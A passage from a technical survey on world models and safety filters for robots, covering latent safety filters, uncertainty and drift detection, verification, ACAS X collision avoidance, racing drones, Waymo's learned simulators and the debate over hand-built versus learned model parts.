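*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested latent filters on dangers that a camera cannot see. In one task, an arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials when the filter had colour and infrared images, but failed to lift it in 17 when the filter had only colour images.

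A common test would not have made the problem obvious. A simple classifier on the colour model's latent state correctly judged whether the wax was too hot 87% of the time. But most images were safe, so a classifier could score well by usually answering "safe". Kim and colleagues therefore estimate how much of the uncertainty about the label an observation removes:

I(Y;X) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y)

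Y is the safety label, X is the observation, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty and infrared images removed 80%. The share of uncertainty removed is only loosely related to accuracy. For example, the best guess from the doorway sensor's first report is also right 87% of the time, but that report removes about 40% of the uncertainty.

The remedy was to use the infrared camera only during training. The world model received colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its input was no more informative than before. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan lowers the risk, but it still couldn't identify the right time to lift it. It lifted the pan earlier than the filter with infrared input did, and at much more variable temperatures.

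In the second task, an arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Spills were clearly visible on camera, but whether the bottle was full beforehand was not. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model assigned such a low probability to only one spill-causing movement.

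Kim and colleagues kept the model and changed the threshold. They used a simpler filter, which predicts 16 steps of the planned movement and switches to a fixed fallback if the highest predicted failure probability exceeds the threshold. They set the threshold by conformal calibration on the 50 spills, with a target of missing at most 12% of them. This gave 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch. With either filter, 14% of new trials with a full bottle ended in a spill. When the bottle was empty, so that pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed the movement in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%.

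The camera-only filter therefore treated full and empty bottles almost alike. Changing its threshold would not help, because the bottles look the same on camera. A robot could weigh the bottle first to find out whether it is full, but this filter only chooses between the planned movement and the fallback, so it never acts to gather information.

### When the model predicts safety without evidence

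A world model can also be wrong about situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on images of a car that had never entered a forbidden area. When they simulated a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it. The predicted image looked normal, so a test of whether the predicted state was familiar could easily miss the error.

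Their filter therefore asks whether the model has evidence for the step from z to z' under action a. Several networks, trained on the same data from different starting points, each predict a distribution over the next latent state. The filter computes a score u:

u = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

If every network gives a visitor a 50% chance of arriving, the average is uncertain but u is zero, because the networks agree that the outcome is random. If half are certain that someone will arrive and half that no one will, the average is the same but u is high. The filter treats a high u as a failure by replacing the classifier's output with

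min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is now the highest acceptable score and κ is a positive constant. V then measures how well the robot can avoid both known failures and steps the model can't predict reliably. This is the opposite of the exploration bonus in EpicWorldModel, which sends a robot towards uncertain futures.

A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of 1,000 starting positions without a filter, in 30% with the original latent filter and in 20% with the new one. The share of runs that ended safely but unfinished rose from 1% to 8%. The new filter replaced 38% of the actions, while the original replaced 7%. A version that used total uncertainty instead of u failed slightly less often, at 18%, but left 28% of runs unfinished. On a real arm playing Jenga, the new filter prevented more collapses than the original in replays of 50 failed attempts.

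Conformal calibration sets ε using held-out recordings from the same source as the training data. It limits how often the filter wrongly flags familiar situations, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones, because nobody has labelled examples of those. A model can also be wrong about familiar situations, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge.

### When predictions drift from observations

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how networks can agree on a wrong prediction. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks in Seo and colleagues' filter had all learned the old speed, so their disagreement stayed low and the car hit an obstacle. Another filter adjusted its threshold when V was inconsistent with its own predictions one step later. It also failed, because V was consistent with the wrong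 model.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction ẑ with the latent state z that the encoder infers once the next observation arrives. The filter chooses a radius q from the recent errors ‖z − ẑ‖ and assigns the next predicted state the lowest V within that radius. If the coasting robot's latent state consisted only of distance and speed, a radius of 0.2 would lower V by about 0.45. At 2.5 metres from the line and one metre per second, V would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would take over.

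The radius adapts through a variable αₜ. After each step,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. The next radius is large enough to cover a share 1 − αₜ₊₁ of the errors so far. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01, so the two balance when one error in five is a miss. A fixed maximum stops the radius from growing until it includes latent states that make no physical sense.

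In hardware tests, Cao and Bansal had a robot arm throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed successful and failed throws under three conditions with four filters, for 480 runs. When the world model received images ten steps late, their filter rescued about twice as many failed throws as the best alternative. In a separate simulation with altered timing or delayed images, the filter of Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures but often stalled, while the adaptive filter completed the most tasks.

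The method's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the simulation's settings, the limit is 47% of steps in a 100-step run and approaches 30% in longer runs. It holds with at least 95% probability if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. The theorem doesn't directly limit how often accidents happen. The filter is also reactive, since the car has to reach the slippery patch before any error appears. If the latent state omits the temperature of the wax, comparing the predicted and inferred states won't reveal the danger, because both omit it.

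### When the filter blocks too much

Each of these remedies can make a filter refuse more actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much of this comes from the latent state. They group recorded steps into cells with similar latent states and actions, and label each step safe or unsafe by its outcome. The overlap is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If a filter makes one decision per cell, it must refuse every cell that contains an unsafe step to block all the recorded unsafe steps, so it also refuses at least this share of the safe ones.

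The overlap depends on the size of the cells and the amount of data, because a single unsafe step makes a whole cell count toward it. At the doorway, every report is occasionally followed by a collision, so with enough data the overlap would reach 100%. This matches the rule of certainty in the previous section, which never lets the robot cross. Overlap is therefore more useful for comparing latent states on the same data than for judging a single filter.

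Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball to a goal past a block that appeared only in the camera images. The first filter used the latent state of an ordinary world model. The second used a world model whose training included safety labels. The third had a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Using conformal calibration, they aimed for each filter to accept 2% of hazards.

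| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all runs ended with the ball hitting a wall or the block. With the separate encoder, only 7% of runs ended that way.

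A filter can meet its average guarantee and still accept a much larger share of one kind of hazard, as the fourth column shows. The first filter accepted about 2% of all hazards, as intended, but 15% of those caused by the block, because its latent state held almost no information about the block. Both filters were tested on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made an action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter distinguished the two scenes in none of the pairs, and the separate encoder's filter did so in 86%.

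Missing information only partly explains the refusals. When the same type of classifier received the true positions and speeds, it still refused 26% of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder. How a latent state represents information therefore seems to matter too. The results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration also used random actions, whereas a planner's actions may lead to different kinds of hazards.

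### What a certificate on the latent model covers

A proof that V stays positive in the latent model applies only to that model. Extending it to the real robot requires a bound on the gap between the model and the robot. Mootz and colleagues describe two margins that a certificate needs.

The first covers errors in the latent dynamics. Lutkus and colleagues proved in 2025 that a certificate carries over if it keeps a margin from the unsafe states proportional to the size of those errors. Suppose the coasting robot keeps 95% of its speed at each step, but the model predicts 94%. From one metre per second, the robot takes 2.0 metres to stop, but the model predicts 1.67. At 1.8 metres from the line, the certificate counts the robot as safe, but the robot overshoots by 20 centimetres. At that speed, the certificate needs a margin of at least 33 centimetres.

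The second margin is necessary because several real states can share one latent state. Another 2026 paper by Mootz calls it the fiber defect:

D(z) = max over states x with latent state z of [ h(x_z) − h(x) ]

Here h measures the true safety of a state, and x_z is the state that has been proved safe. Suppose the latent state records the coasting robot's distance d but not its speed. A stationary robot has h = d and one moving at one metre per second has h = d − 2, so if x_z is the stationary robot, the defect is 2. The certificate then covers only distances of at least two metres, even for a robot that is barely moving.

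Both margins depend on the true state, so an engineer can measure them in a simulator or a laboratory with extra sensors, but not from camera images alone. None of the filters above has a proof that covers the whole system, which Nakamura and colleagues attribute to the combined errors of the world model, the classifier and V.

### Passing the world model to a verifier

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes making the size of this gap part of the certificate. The designer starts with a formal specification, such as "eventually deliver the package and always avoid collisions", which software turns into a reward. While the agent learns to earn that reward, it learns a world model simple enough for a model checker, a program that computes whether a system meets a specification. The model checker's results guide further learning.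 The certificate includes both how well the policy satisfies the specification in the model and how closely the model matches the environment.

For example, a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor may plan a route through a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data doesn't include the forklifts there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data on the shortcut.

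Generating the reward is also difficult. Learning from specifications in the usual temporal logic is intractable in general, so Delgrange favours a logic that discounts later events and allows efficient learning. However, discounting also gives less weight to a late collision, as with the discounted budgets in the previous section.

He proposes that in unfamiliar surroundings, a language model write a new specification and a world model in the form of a program. The verifier would return counterexamples, and the language model would revise its work.

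The paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments. It cites earlier results for some parts, including ways to measure how much a learned model differs from its environment and a method for checking that a new policy is no worse than the old one. Combining the parts is still an open problem. Delgrange writes that current estimates of the model's error are overly cautious and often assume that the data come from a fixed policy or cover every state. Repeated verification may also be too slow, and the generated programs may be inconsistent.

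A verifier also can't determine from the program alone whether the program describes the real world. Given one of the Pinductor programs that treat lava as impassable, a model checker would correctly report that no policy can enter the lava in that program, although an agent in the real game can.

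## Hand-built parts, learned parts and the systems that combine them

A model checker can test a policy against a program, but it doesn't supply the program. People can write each part of a POMDP from physics, rules or specifications, or fit it to data. Most working systems combine hand-written and learned parts. The choice affects how much data a system needs, how well it works in unfamiliar situations and how easily an engineer can find its mistakes.

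### Choosing a source for each part

A hand-built part needs little data. Three recorded steps were enough to estimate how fast the coasting robot slows, because the modeller already knew that friction removes a fixed fraction of its speed at each step. A neural network has to learn both this pattern and the rate of slowing from recordings at every speed and on every floor where the robot will drive.

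The network is often more accurate than an equation within the range of its training data, because it can pick up effects that nobody thought of. Outside that range its output is a guess, whereas a correct equation still holds. But equations also rest on assumptions. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) found in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that classical planning methods for racing drones matched or beat their trained network in idealised conditions. The performance of those methods collapsed when the physics was more complicated or the estimate of the drone's position was uncertain.

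Rare events are the strongest reason to write a part by hand. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for passenger jets at about one per 650 million flight hours. At today's 75 million hours a year, that is one collision about every nine years. That is too few examples to train a classifier, but a designer who has never seen a collision can still forbid two aircraft to come within a stated distance of each other.

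Neither hand-built nor learned parts are clearly faster to run. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), vision-language models are too slow to control a car in real time. Detailed physics engines can also be slow, so engineers sometimes train a small network to imitate one.

Hand-built parts are usually easier to check than learned ones. An engineer can compare an arrival rate of 0.1 with records from an open door, but there is no record to compare with any one of the millions of weights in a network.

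These considerations lead to a common division of labour, which has exceptions:

| Part | Usual source | Reason | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Learned | Nobody can write down what a person looks like in every image | Aircraft transponders report altitude as a number, so a written filter is enough |
| Dynamics | Either | Equations describe rigid machines well, but soft objects and people much less well | |
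| Reward | Written | The owner decides what counts as success | People can compare two answers from a language model but can't write a formula for a good one |
| Forbidden outcomes | Written | Disasters are rare and expensive to record | Spilled sweets are cheap, so Nakamura and colleagues could record 150 spills and train a classifier on them |

The exceptions suggest that whether to build a part by hand or learn it depends less on which part it is than on whether anyone understands the mechanism and how easily people can collect examples of the cases that matter. A part can also be readable without being hand-written. A language model wrote Pinductor's programs, and an engineer can read them line by line.

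### ACAS X: a written model and a computed policy

ACAS X warns pilots when another aircraft is on course to hit theirs and tells them whether to climb or descend. Its predecessor, TCAS, which regulators still require on large aircraft, follows written rules. TCAS assumes that both aircraft will keep their current velocities and that the pilot will respond after five seconds. It calculates whether climbing or descending would leave more space between them, then picks the mildest instruction that leaves enough.

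Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots follow its instructions. But it gave more unnecessary alerts as traffic grew. Engineers found this hard to fix because changing one rule could alter the collision risk in situations that seemed unrelated. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the crew of one followed an air traffic controller whose instructions contradicted TCAS. Katz and colleagues count the system's fixed assumptions about behaviour among the causes of the collision.

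The designers of ACAS X wrote a model of the encounter instead and had a computer work out the rules. RTCA, an American standards body, accepted it as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). The version that gives vertical instructions has these parts:

| Part | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| State | Relative altitude, both vertical speeds, the last instruction, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally | Written |
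| Dynamics | The other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay | Written |
| Belief | Weighted samples of the state, based on filtered surveillance reports | Written |
| Reward | A large penalty for a collision and small ones for giving, strengthening or reversing an instruction | Written, then tuned in simulation |
| Policy | A table with a value for each instruction in each state | Computed |
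| Test encounters | Paths of pairs of aircraft | Learned from radar data |

The random delay lets the planner prepare for slow pilots. Each second, a pilot who hasn't yet responded has a fixed probability of responding. If that probability were 0.2, the average delay would be five seconds, the delay TCAS assumes, but 11% of pilots would still not have responded after ten seconds.

The computer fills the table by value iteration, working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) counts 16 possible instructions, plus "clear of conflict" for when the pilot doesn't need to do anything.

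The model produces some behaviour that is not obvious and that nobody wrote as a rule. If the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude but still some way off, it can be best to wait until it is clearer whether that aircraft will pass above or below. If a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would prevent it, the table recommends neither.

In flight, ACAS X uses QMDP to choose instructions, averaging the table's values over its belief. QMDP made the doorway robot wait forever instead of looking, but it suits this task better because surveillance reports keep arriving whatever the pilot does.

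The engineers tested the policy against different models from the one used to compute it, because simulating encounters with the planner's own assumptions would mainly have checked the arithmetic. They fitted the test models to radar data, including nine months of tracks covering much of the continental United States. These models can reproduce patterns that the planner's random accelerations leave out, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes.

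Tuning the penalties in ACAS X took 15 months. Test pilots flew 279 scripted encounters, and a nine-month trial in ordinary traffic showed that the alerts and tracking algorithms still needed changes. A person can read the system's list of assumptions but could not judge its policy by reading millions of table entries, so regulators had to rely on the assumptions, simulations and flight tests together.

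Researchers have since trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less memory. They used formal methods to check properties of these networks, for example that the network always recommends climbing when both aircraft are in level flight and the other one is below. This check is possible because the inputs are named quantities like altitude, and the property would be harder to state if the inputs were camera images.

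### Residual models and racing drones

When an equation is nearly right, engineers can keep it and learn only its errors. The result is a residual model:

s' = f(s,a) + g(s,a)

Here f is the written model and g is the residual, which engineers fit to the differences between what f predicts and what happens. Suppose the coasting robot moves onto a carpet, where it keeps 90% of its speed at each step instead of the 95% in its equation. The differences are −0.05 metres per second at a speed of one metre per second and −0.025 at half that speed. The residual only has to learn this small correction because f already predicts the rest of the motion.

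Swift, the racing drone of Kaufmann and colleagues, used residuals for both dynamics and perception. In flight, a hand-written algorithm estimates the drone's movement from camera images and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. A trained network finds the corners of the racing gates in the images, and hand-written geometric code uses those corners and a map of the track to calculate the drone's position. A Kalman filter combines the two estimates, and a second, small network converts the combined estimate into commands for thrust and rotation.

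Kaufmann and colleagues trained the control network by reinforcement learning in a simulator based on the equations for lift, drag and torque. They then flew the real drone around the track while motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. They compared those recordings with the simulator and with the drone's own estimates to measure the errors in each.

The errors in the dynamics were largely repeatable, so they used nearest-neighbour regression, which looks up the corrections recorded in the most similar situations. The errors in perception varied at random, so they used Gaussian processes, which predict a distribution of errors instead of a single one. They added both residuals to the simulator and continued training there. In POMDP terms, the perception residual helps supply an observation model whose observations are estimates of the state, so they didn't have to model the camera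 images.

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two by being slower. Its state did not include the opponent, so it could not avoid the other drone or slow down when safely ahead. Its perception system also relied on the track looking the same as in training, while human pilots cope much better with changes in lighting.

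Swift's main practical drawback was that it needed motion capture on the track before a race. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that needed no motion-capture data for tuning and was competitive with a champion pilot. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that flew with a single camera and inertial sensors. The team entered it in an April 2025 competition that banned external positioning systems.

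MonoRace's perception also combines a trained network, which marks the gates in each image, with a hand-built model of how the drone moves. The team used the known size and shape of the gates instead of motion capture. After a crash or repair, they flew the course slowly, calculated where the gates should have appeared in the images, and adjusted the assumed camera angles until the calculated positions matched the observed ones as closely as possible.

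Bahnam and colleagues varied the simulator's physical constants during training, most of them by 40% or 50%, to prepare the control network for errors in the simulator. The network learned to fly many slightly different drones and didn't need an exact model of any one. On the drone's fastest run, the measured forces sometimes differed from the standard model by more than 30%, but the drone stayed stable.

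MonoRace won the competition's time trial and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, although the published results list no finishing time for either drone in the final. Its fastest run took 16.56 seconds. The most reliable version of its controller completed 38 of 43 flights. The simulator predicted race times well but crash rates less well, because it did not accurately model the vision errors that caused some of the crashes. Varying the physics prepared the drone for errors in T, but not for all errors in perception.

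### Learned driving simulators

Driving simulators need to model other road users as well as physics, and road users are harder to describe with equations. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind.

DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied set of videos, from which it learned how scenes look and change. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar readings (distances measured by laser). Engineers can specify the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or describe the weather in words. Either the driving software or an engineer controls the simulated car.

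An older method replays recorded drives. The surrounding traffic moves as it did in the recording even if the simulated car brakes or swerves, so in effect T ignores the action. Another method reconstructs a recorded scene in 3D, but the images degrade when the car leaves the original route because the cameras never recorded what lies there. The learned simulator fills in what is missing, so it can show what might have happened if the car had driven on instead of giving way.

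Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Many events like these are missing from its cars' recordings, so the company wants to simulate them but has little real data to check the simulations against. A simulated elephant may look right but move unlike a real one. Waymo's post shows many examples but reports no measurements of how accurately the simulator predicts sensor readings or traffic behaviour.

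An engineer can check more if the simulator also keeps an explicit description of the scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulator in which a compact list of objects and road features specifies the scene, and learned models turn that list into camera and lidar data. The list acts as the state, and the learned models act as the observation function Z. If a simulated car drives through a wall, an engineer can find the error in the listed positions without interpreting pixels.

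### Training robots in generated worlds

World Labs argued in June 2026 that systems built to look plausible could not be trusted to train a robot. The following month, the company presented a system for that purpose, which combines generated environments with robot simulation. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Engineers record a real robot, its sensors, its surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task.
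2. The system reconstructs the task as an interactive simulation, using different modelling techniques for different objects. A stretchy cable, for example, needs a different treatment from a box.
3. Engineers carry out the same series of movements in the simulation and in reality, and compare the results.
4. The simulation varies the objects, lighting, physics and camera positions, and a policy learns from these variations before it controls the real robot.

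World Labs reports that policies trained this way learned to route cables, transfer test tubes and pick single pencils out of a pile. Five of them worked for an hour without human help. The company stresses that the policies used no real-world training data, but people still had to collect real recordings for each task to build the simulation's T and Z.

The company also claims that the simulation predicts which version of a policy will do better on a real robot. It tested this on one task, handing over a cube, with 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials for each version. Half the real trials used cube positions like those in training and half used new ones. If a policy succeeds in 80% of 50 trials, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the real trials can distinguish a good policy from a bad one but not two similar policies.

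Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* makes a similar claim for a learned simulator that needs only starting images, not a reconstruction of the scene. Across eight policies, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with real results, and Runway says the simulator outperformed a method that reconstructs scenes. With so few policies, a standard 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.74 to 0.99. Both companies sell world models, and neither result settles whether reconstruction is worth the extra work. A high correlation also doesn't show that a simulator estimates absolute risk correctly, because one that halved every policy's failure rate would still rank the policies perfectly.

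### Rules that correct a language model

Software and games often have exact rules, which language models learn imperfectly. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, combine a small language model with rules written as short Python programs. Given a history and an action, the language model assigns each candidate for the next state and reward a likelihood pᵢ. Each rule j gives the candidate a score eᵢⱼ, usually between −1 and 1, or 0 if the rule does not apply. The system then picks the candidate with the highest value of

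pᵢ exp(γEᵢ), where Eᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ eᵢⱼ

The weights wⱼ come from a set of development questions. The scale γ depends on the candidates:

γ = 1 + maxₖ ln pₖ − minₖ ln pₖ

Suppose the language model gives one candidate 0.9 and another 0.1, and a rule with weight 1 gives the first a score of −1. Then γ is 1 + ln 9, or about 3.2, and the first candidate's value falls to 0.9 × e^(−3.2), or about 0.04, so the second candidate wins. With γ fixed at 1, the first would have a value of 0.33 and win despite the rule.

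γ always exceeds the largest gap between the log-likelihoods, so a full penalty from one rule of weight 1 outweighs the language model's preference, however confident the model is, unless other rules offset it. Zhao and colleagues call the penalty soft because no candidate's value falls to exactly zero, but in practice an incorrect rule can still determine the choice, just as a correct one can.

People did not write the rules. The method builds both parts in turn:

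1. The system groups similar errors that the language model made on the development questions. GPT-5-mini, a larger language model, writes a rule to correct each group.
2. The system keeps a rule only if it improves accuracy on those questions.
3. It fine-tunes the small language model on examples that the rules cover poorly. It keeps every example to which no rule applies, and samples the others with probability proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of rules that apply.
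4. It removes rules that have become harmful, and GPT-5-mini writes new ones for the errors that remain.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on ScienceWorld (simple science experiments), WebShop (online shopping) and PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft). The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions about the next state that each version answered correctly:

| Test and language model | Fine-tuned on all the data | Fine-tuned on selected data | Rules alone | Rules and language model |
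|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, Llama 1B | 64.4 | 61.7 | 54.7 | 68.3 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen 4B | 68.3 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 71.0 |
| WebShop, Llama 1B | 47.5 | 45.9 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| WebShop, Qwen 4B | 47.3 | 46.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| PlanCraft, Llama 1B | 80.5 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 87.7 |
| PlanCraft, Qwen 4B | 90.1 | 85.1 | 77.0 | 88.4 |

The combination beat full fine-tuning in five of the six rows, with 35% to 60% of the training data. On WebShop, the rules accounted for nearly all of the combination's performance. They answered every question about searches correctly, while both fine-tuned models got all of them wrong. On ScienceWorld, the language model beat the rules and the combination beat both, which is clearer evidence that the rules and the model complement each other.

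Fixing γ at 1 reduced Llama's score on WebShop from 92.2% to 61.3%, as one would expect if the rules often have to override a confident language model. Putting rules in the prompt helped much less, apparently because small models often don't follow them.

Guiding an agent is harder than picking the right answer from a list. In 100 open-ended shopping sessions, advice from the combined model raised an agent's average reward from 0.276 to 0.328, while advice from the model without the rules did not help. The test used only one-step lookahead.

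Step 2 keeps a rule only if it improves accuracy on the development questions, which would be a problem in a safety-critical system. If none of those questions involves a collision, step 2 would discard a correct rule about collisions. A designer would have to add such rules by hand and exempt them from the test.

### The case for learning everything

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI systems. Drawing on seventy years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, Sutton argued that hand-built knowledge helps at first, but that general methods based on search and learning overtake it as computing power grows.

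Another argument is that a hand-designed interface between parts can discard information the planner needs. Suppose a perception module tells the doorway robot's planner only which state is most likely. At the start it reports "absent", although crossing carries a 30% risk of collision. With a reward of −100 for a collision, crossing on that report has an expected reward of −23, while the best policy achieves about −0.1. The module correctly identifies the most likely state, but the designer should have made it report probabilities. An end-to-end system, a single network trained to turn raw sensor data into steering commands, has no such interface and can learn what information to pass on.

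But the designer can also fix the interface by passing on the probability, as Perception-Based Beliefs does. Waymo trains all the components of its driving model together, and they pass each other learned lists of numbers along with named objects and road features. An error in the final trajectory can therefore change what the perception component learns, while an engineer or a checking program can still inspect the named objects.

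The history of games is also less one-sided than the essay suggests. The programs that beat champions at chess and Go searched with the exact rules of the game, a transition function T that people had written by hand. MuZero later learned to plan without being given those rules, which supports Sutton's argument, but it practised in a perfect simulator.

Drone racing gives some support to both sides. Swift used a conventional controller for low-level control, while MonoRace's network sends commands directly to the motors, so learning has replaced another hand-built part. But Bahnam and colleagues wrote in 2026 that policies trained end to end from images had not yet matched systems with separate state estimation.

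In driving, the dispute is also commercial. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems, but they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start.

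Waymo's and Tesla's designs are more similar than they seem in this argument. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Waymo, like Tesla, trains the model that drives its commercial fleet end to end. Waymo mostly adds parts around that model, including lidar, radar, detailed maps and a separate, partly learned layer that checks each planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

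Waymo's 2026 post praises large models for letting data replace "brittle human priors", then recommends maps as a powerful prior. These positions are compatible if sensor data can override the map. The map then works like a starting belief, which is useful in fog and which the car revises when its sensors detect a temporary stop sign.

Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That is evidence for the whole system but doesn't show how much the checking layer contributes. To show that, Waymo would have to publish how often the layer intervened and what would have happened otherwise, which it could estimate, for example, in simulation.

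### The case for models that people can check

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, makes an ambitious case for explicit models. It proposes that an AI system in a dangerous role should come with a mathematical model of its effects on the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must produce a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. The AI system can still be a neural network that nobody understands, as it can when a shield is used. Delgrange's research agenda for learned world models uses the same three components.

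The main advantage is that people can argue about the assumptions before an accident. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that learned world models usually leave out operating limits, safety constraints and the assumptions on which a safety claim depends. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer approving a car also needs to know how its risk changes if visibility drops during a journey, and at what point it should stop.

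Zou adds that perception, planning, simulation and monitoring may each use a different definition of acceptable risk. An explicit model gives engineers one place to compare these definitions, but she presents this as a requirement for future world models, not as a result from tests of a working system.

Critics object that nobody can build such models for systems that act in the open world. ACAS X shows how quickly size becomes a problem. With 20 levels for each of its five state variables, a table would cover 3.2 million states, and ten variables would raise that to about ten trillion. The designers kept the table small by reducing all horizontal movement to one number. The joint problem with several other aircraft would be too large, so ACAS X evaluates each aircraft separately and picks the instruction whose worst value across them is highest. A general-purpose assistant that writes emails,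 edits software and gives advice has no comparably short list of variables.

One reply is that a safety model can be much cruder than the world. A shield stays valid even if its model allows movements that could never happen, so a designer can describe a pedestrian as someone who may walk in any direction at up to some maximum speed, without predicting where the pedestrian will go. But the cruder model makes the shield more cautious, and on a crowded pavement it may never let a delivery robot move. For an assistant whose effects depend on other people's decisions, a shield that allowed for every possible reaction would rule out nearly every action.

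Another reply is that AI systems could write the models. Pinductor and the rules from Zhao and colleagues show that language models can do this for small worlds. But some of Pinductor's programs were wrong about the world they described, so people or further tests would still have to check each assumption, and larger world models contain more assumptions.

The narrow version of the proposal is therefore much easier to defend than the general one. Aircraft collision avoidance has a handful of relevant variables, well-understood physics and decades of radar data. Even there, approval of ACAS X depended on flight tests as well as the model. Guarantees of this kind seem realistic for similarly limited tasks, but there is little evidence yet that they can cover a general AI system.

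### How combinations fail

A correct rule can't prevent an accident if it receives the wrong state. Many gliders and ultralight aircraft carry no transponder. If no other sensor detects them, ACAS X has no position to look up in its table and gives no warning, however well its designers chose the penalties.

Adding another rule doesn't help if it relies on the same perception. When someone is in the doorway, the robot's sensor misses them 20% of the time. A second program that blocks crossings after this sensor detects motion would miss them in the same 20% of cases. If the second program had its own sensor with the same error rate and independent errors, both would miss the person only 4% of the time.

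Waymo describes its checking layer as independent, but according to its 2025 post, the component that plans the car's trajectories also produces signals used to check them. If the layer depends on those signals, an object the car's perception misses could be missing from both the plan and the check. Waymo doesn't explain in the post how far the planning component and the checking layer share inputs.

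Parts that pass separate tests can also fail when combined. For example, a drone's state estimator may be accurate in slow flight, and its controller may be stable when given perfect estimates. The drone can still crash if fast manoeuvres blur the images and the worse estimates lead to even rougher manoeuvres. Testing both parts together in simulation reveals the problem only if the simulator includes the blur.

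A learned correction has the opposite weakness to a rule, since it can make a correct hand-written model wrong. Suppose engineers fit the coasting robot's correction on carpet and then send the robot onto a tiled floor, where the original equation is exact. At one metre per second, the corrected model predicts that the robot will stop after 1.0 metre, but it coasts for 2.0. If a closed door is 1.5 metres away, the robot hits it, which the original equation would have predicted.

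Engineers can limit this risk by reducing the correction to zero in situations unlike those in the data. Gaussian processes often do this automatically, because far from their data their predictions return to a default value, which the engineer can set to zero. But this works only if the model's inputs in the new situation differ from those in the data. If the state contains the robot's position and speed relative to the door, but not the type of floor, the model receives the same inputs in the tiled room as in the carpeted one and applies the full correction.
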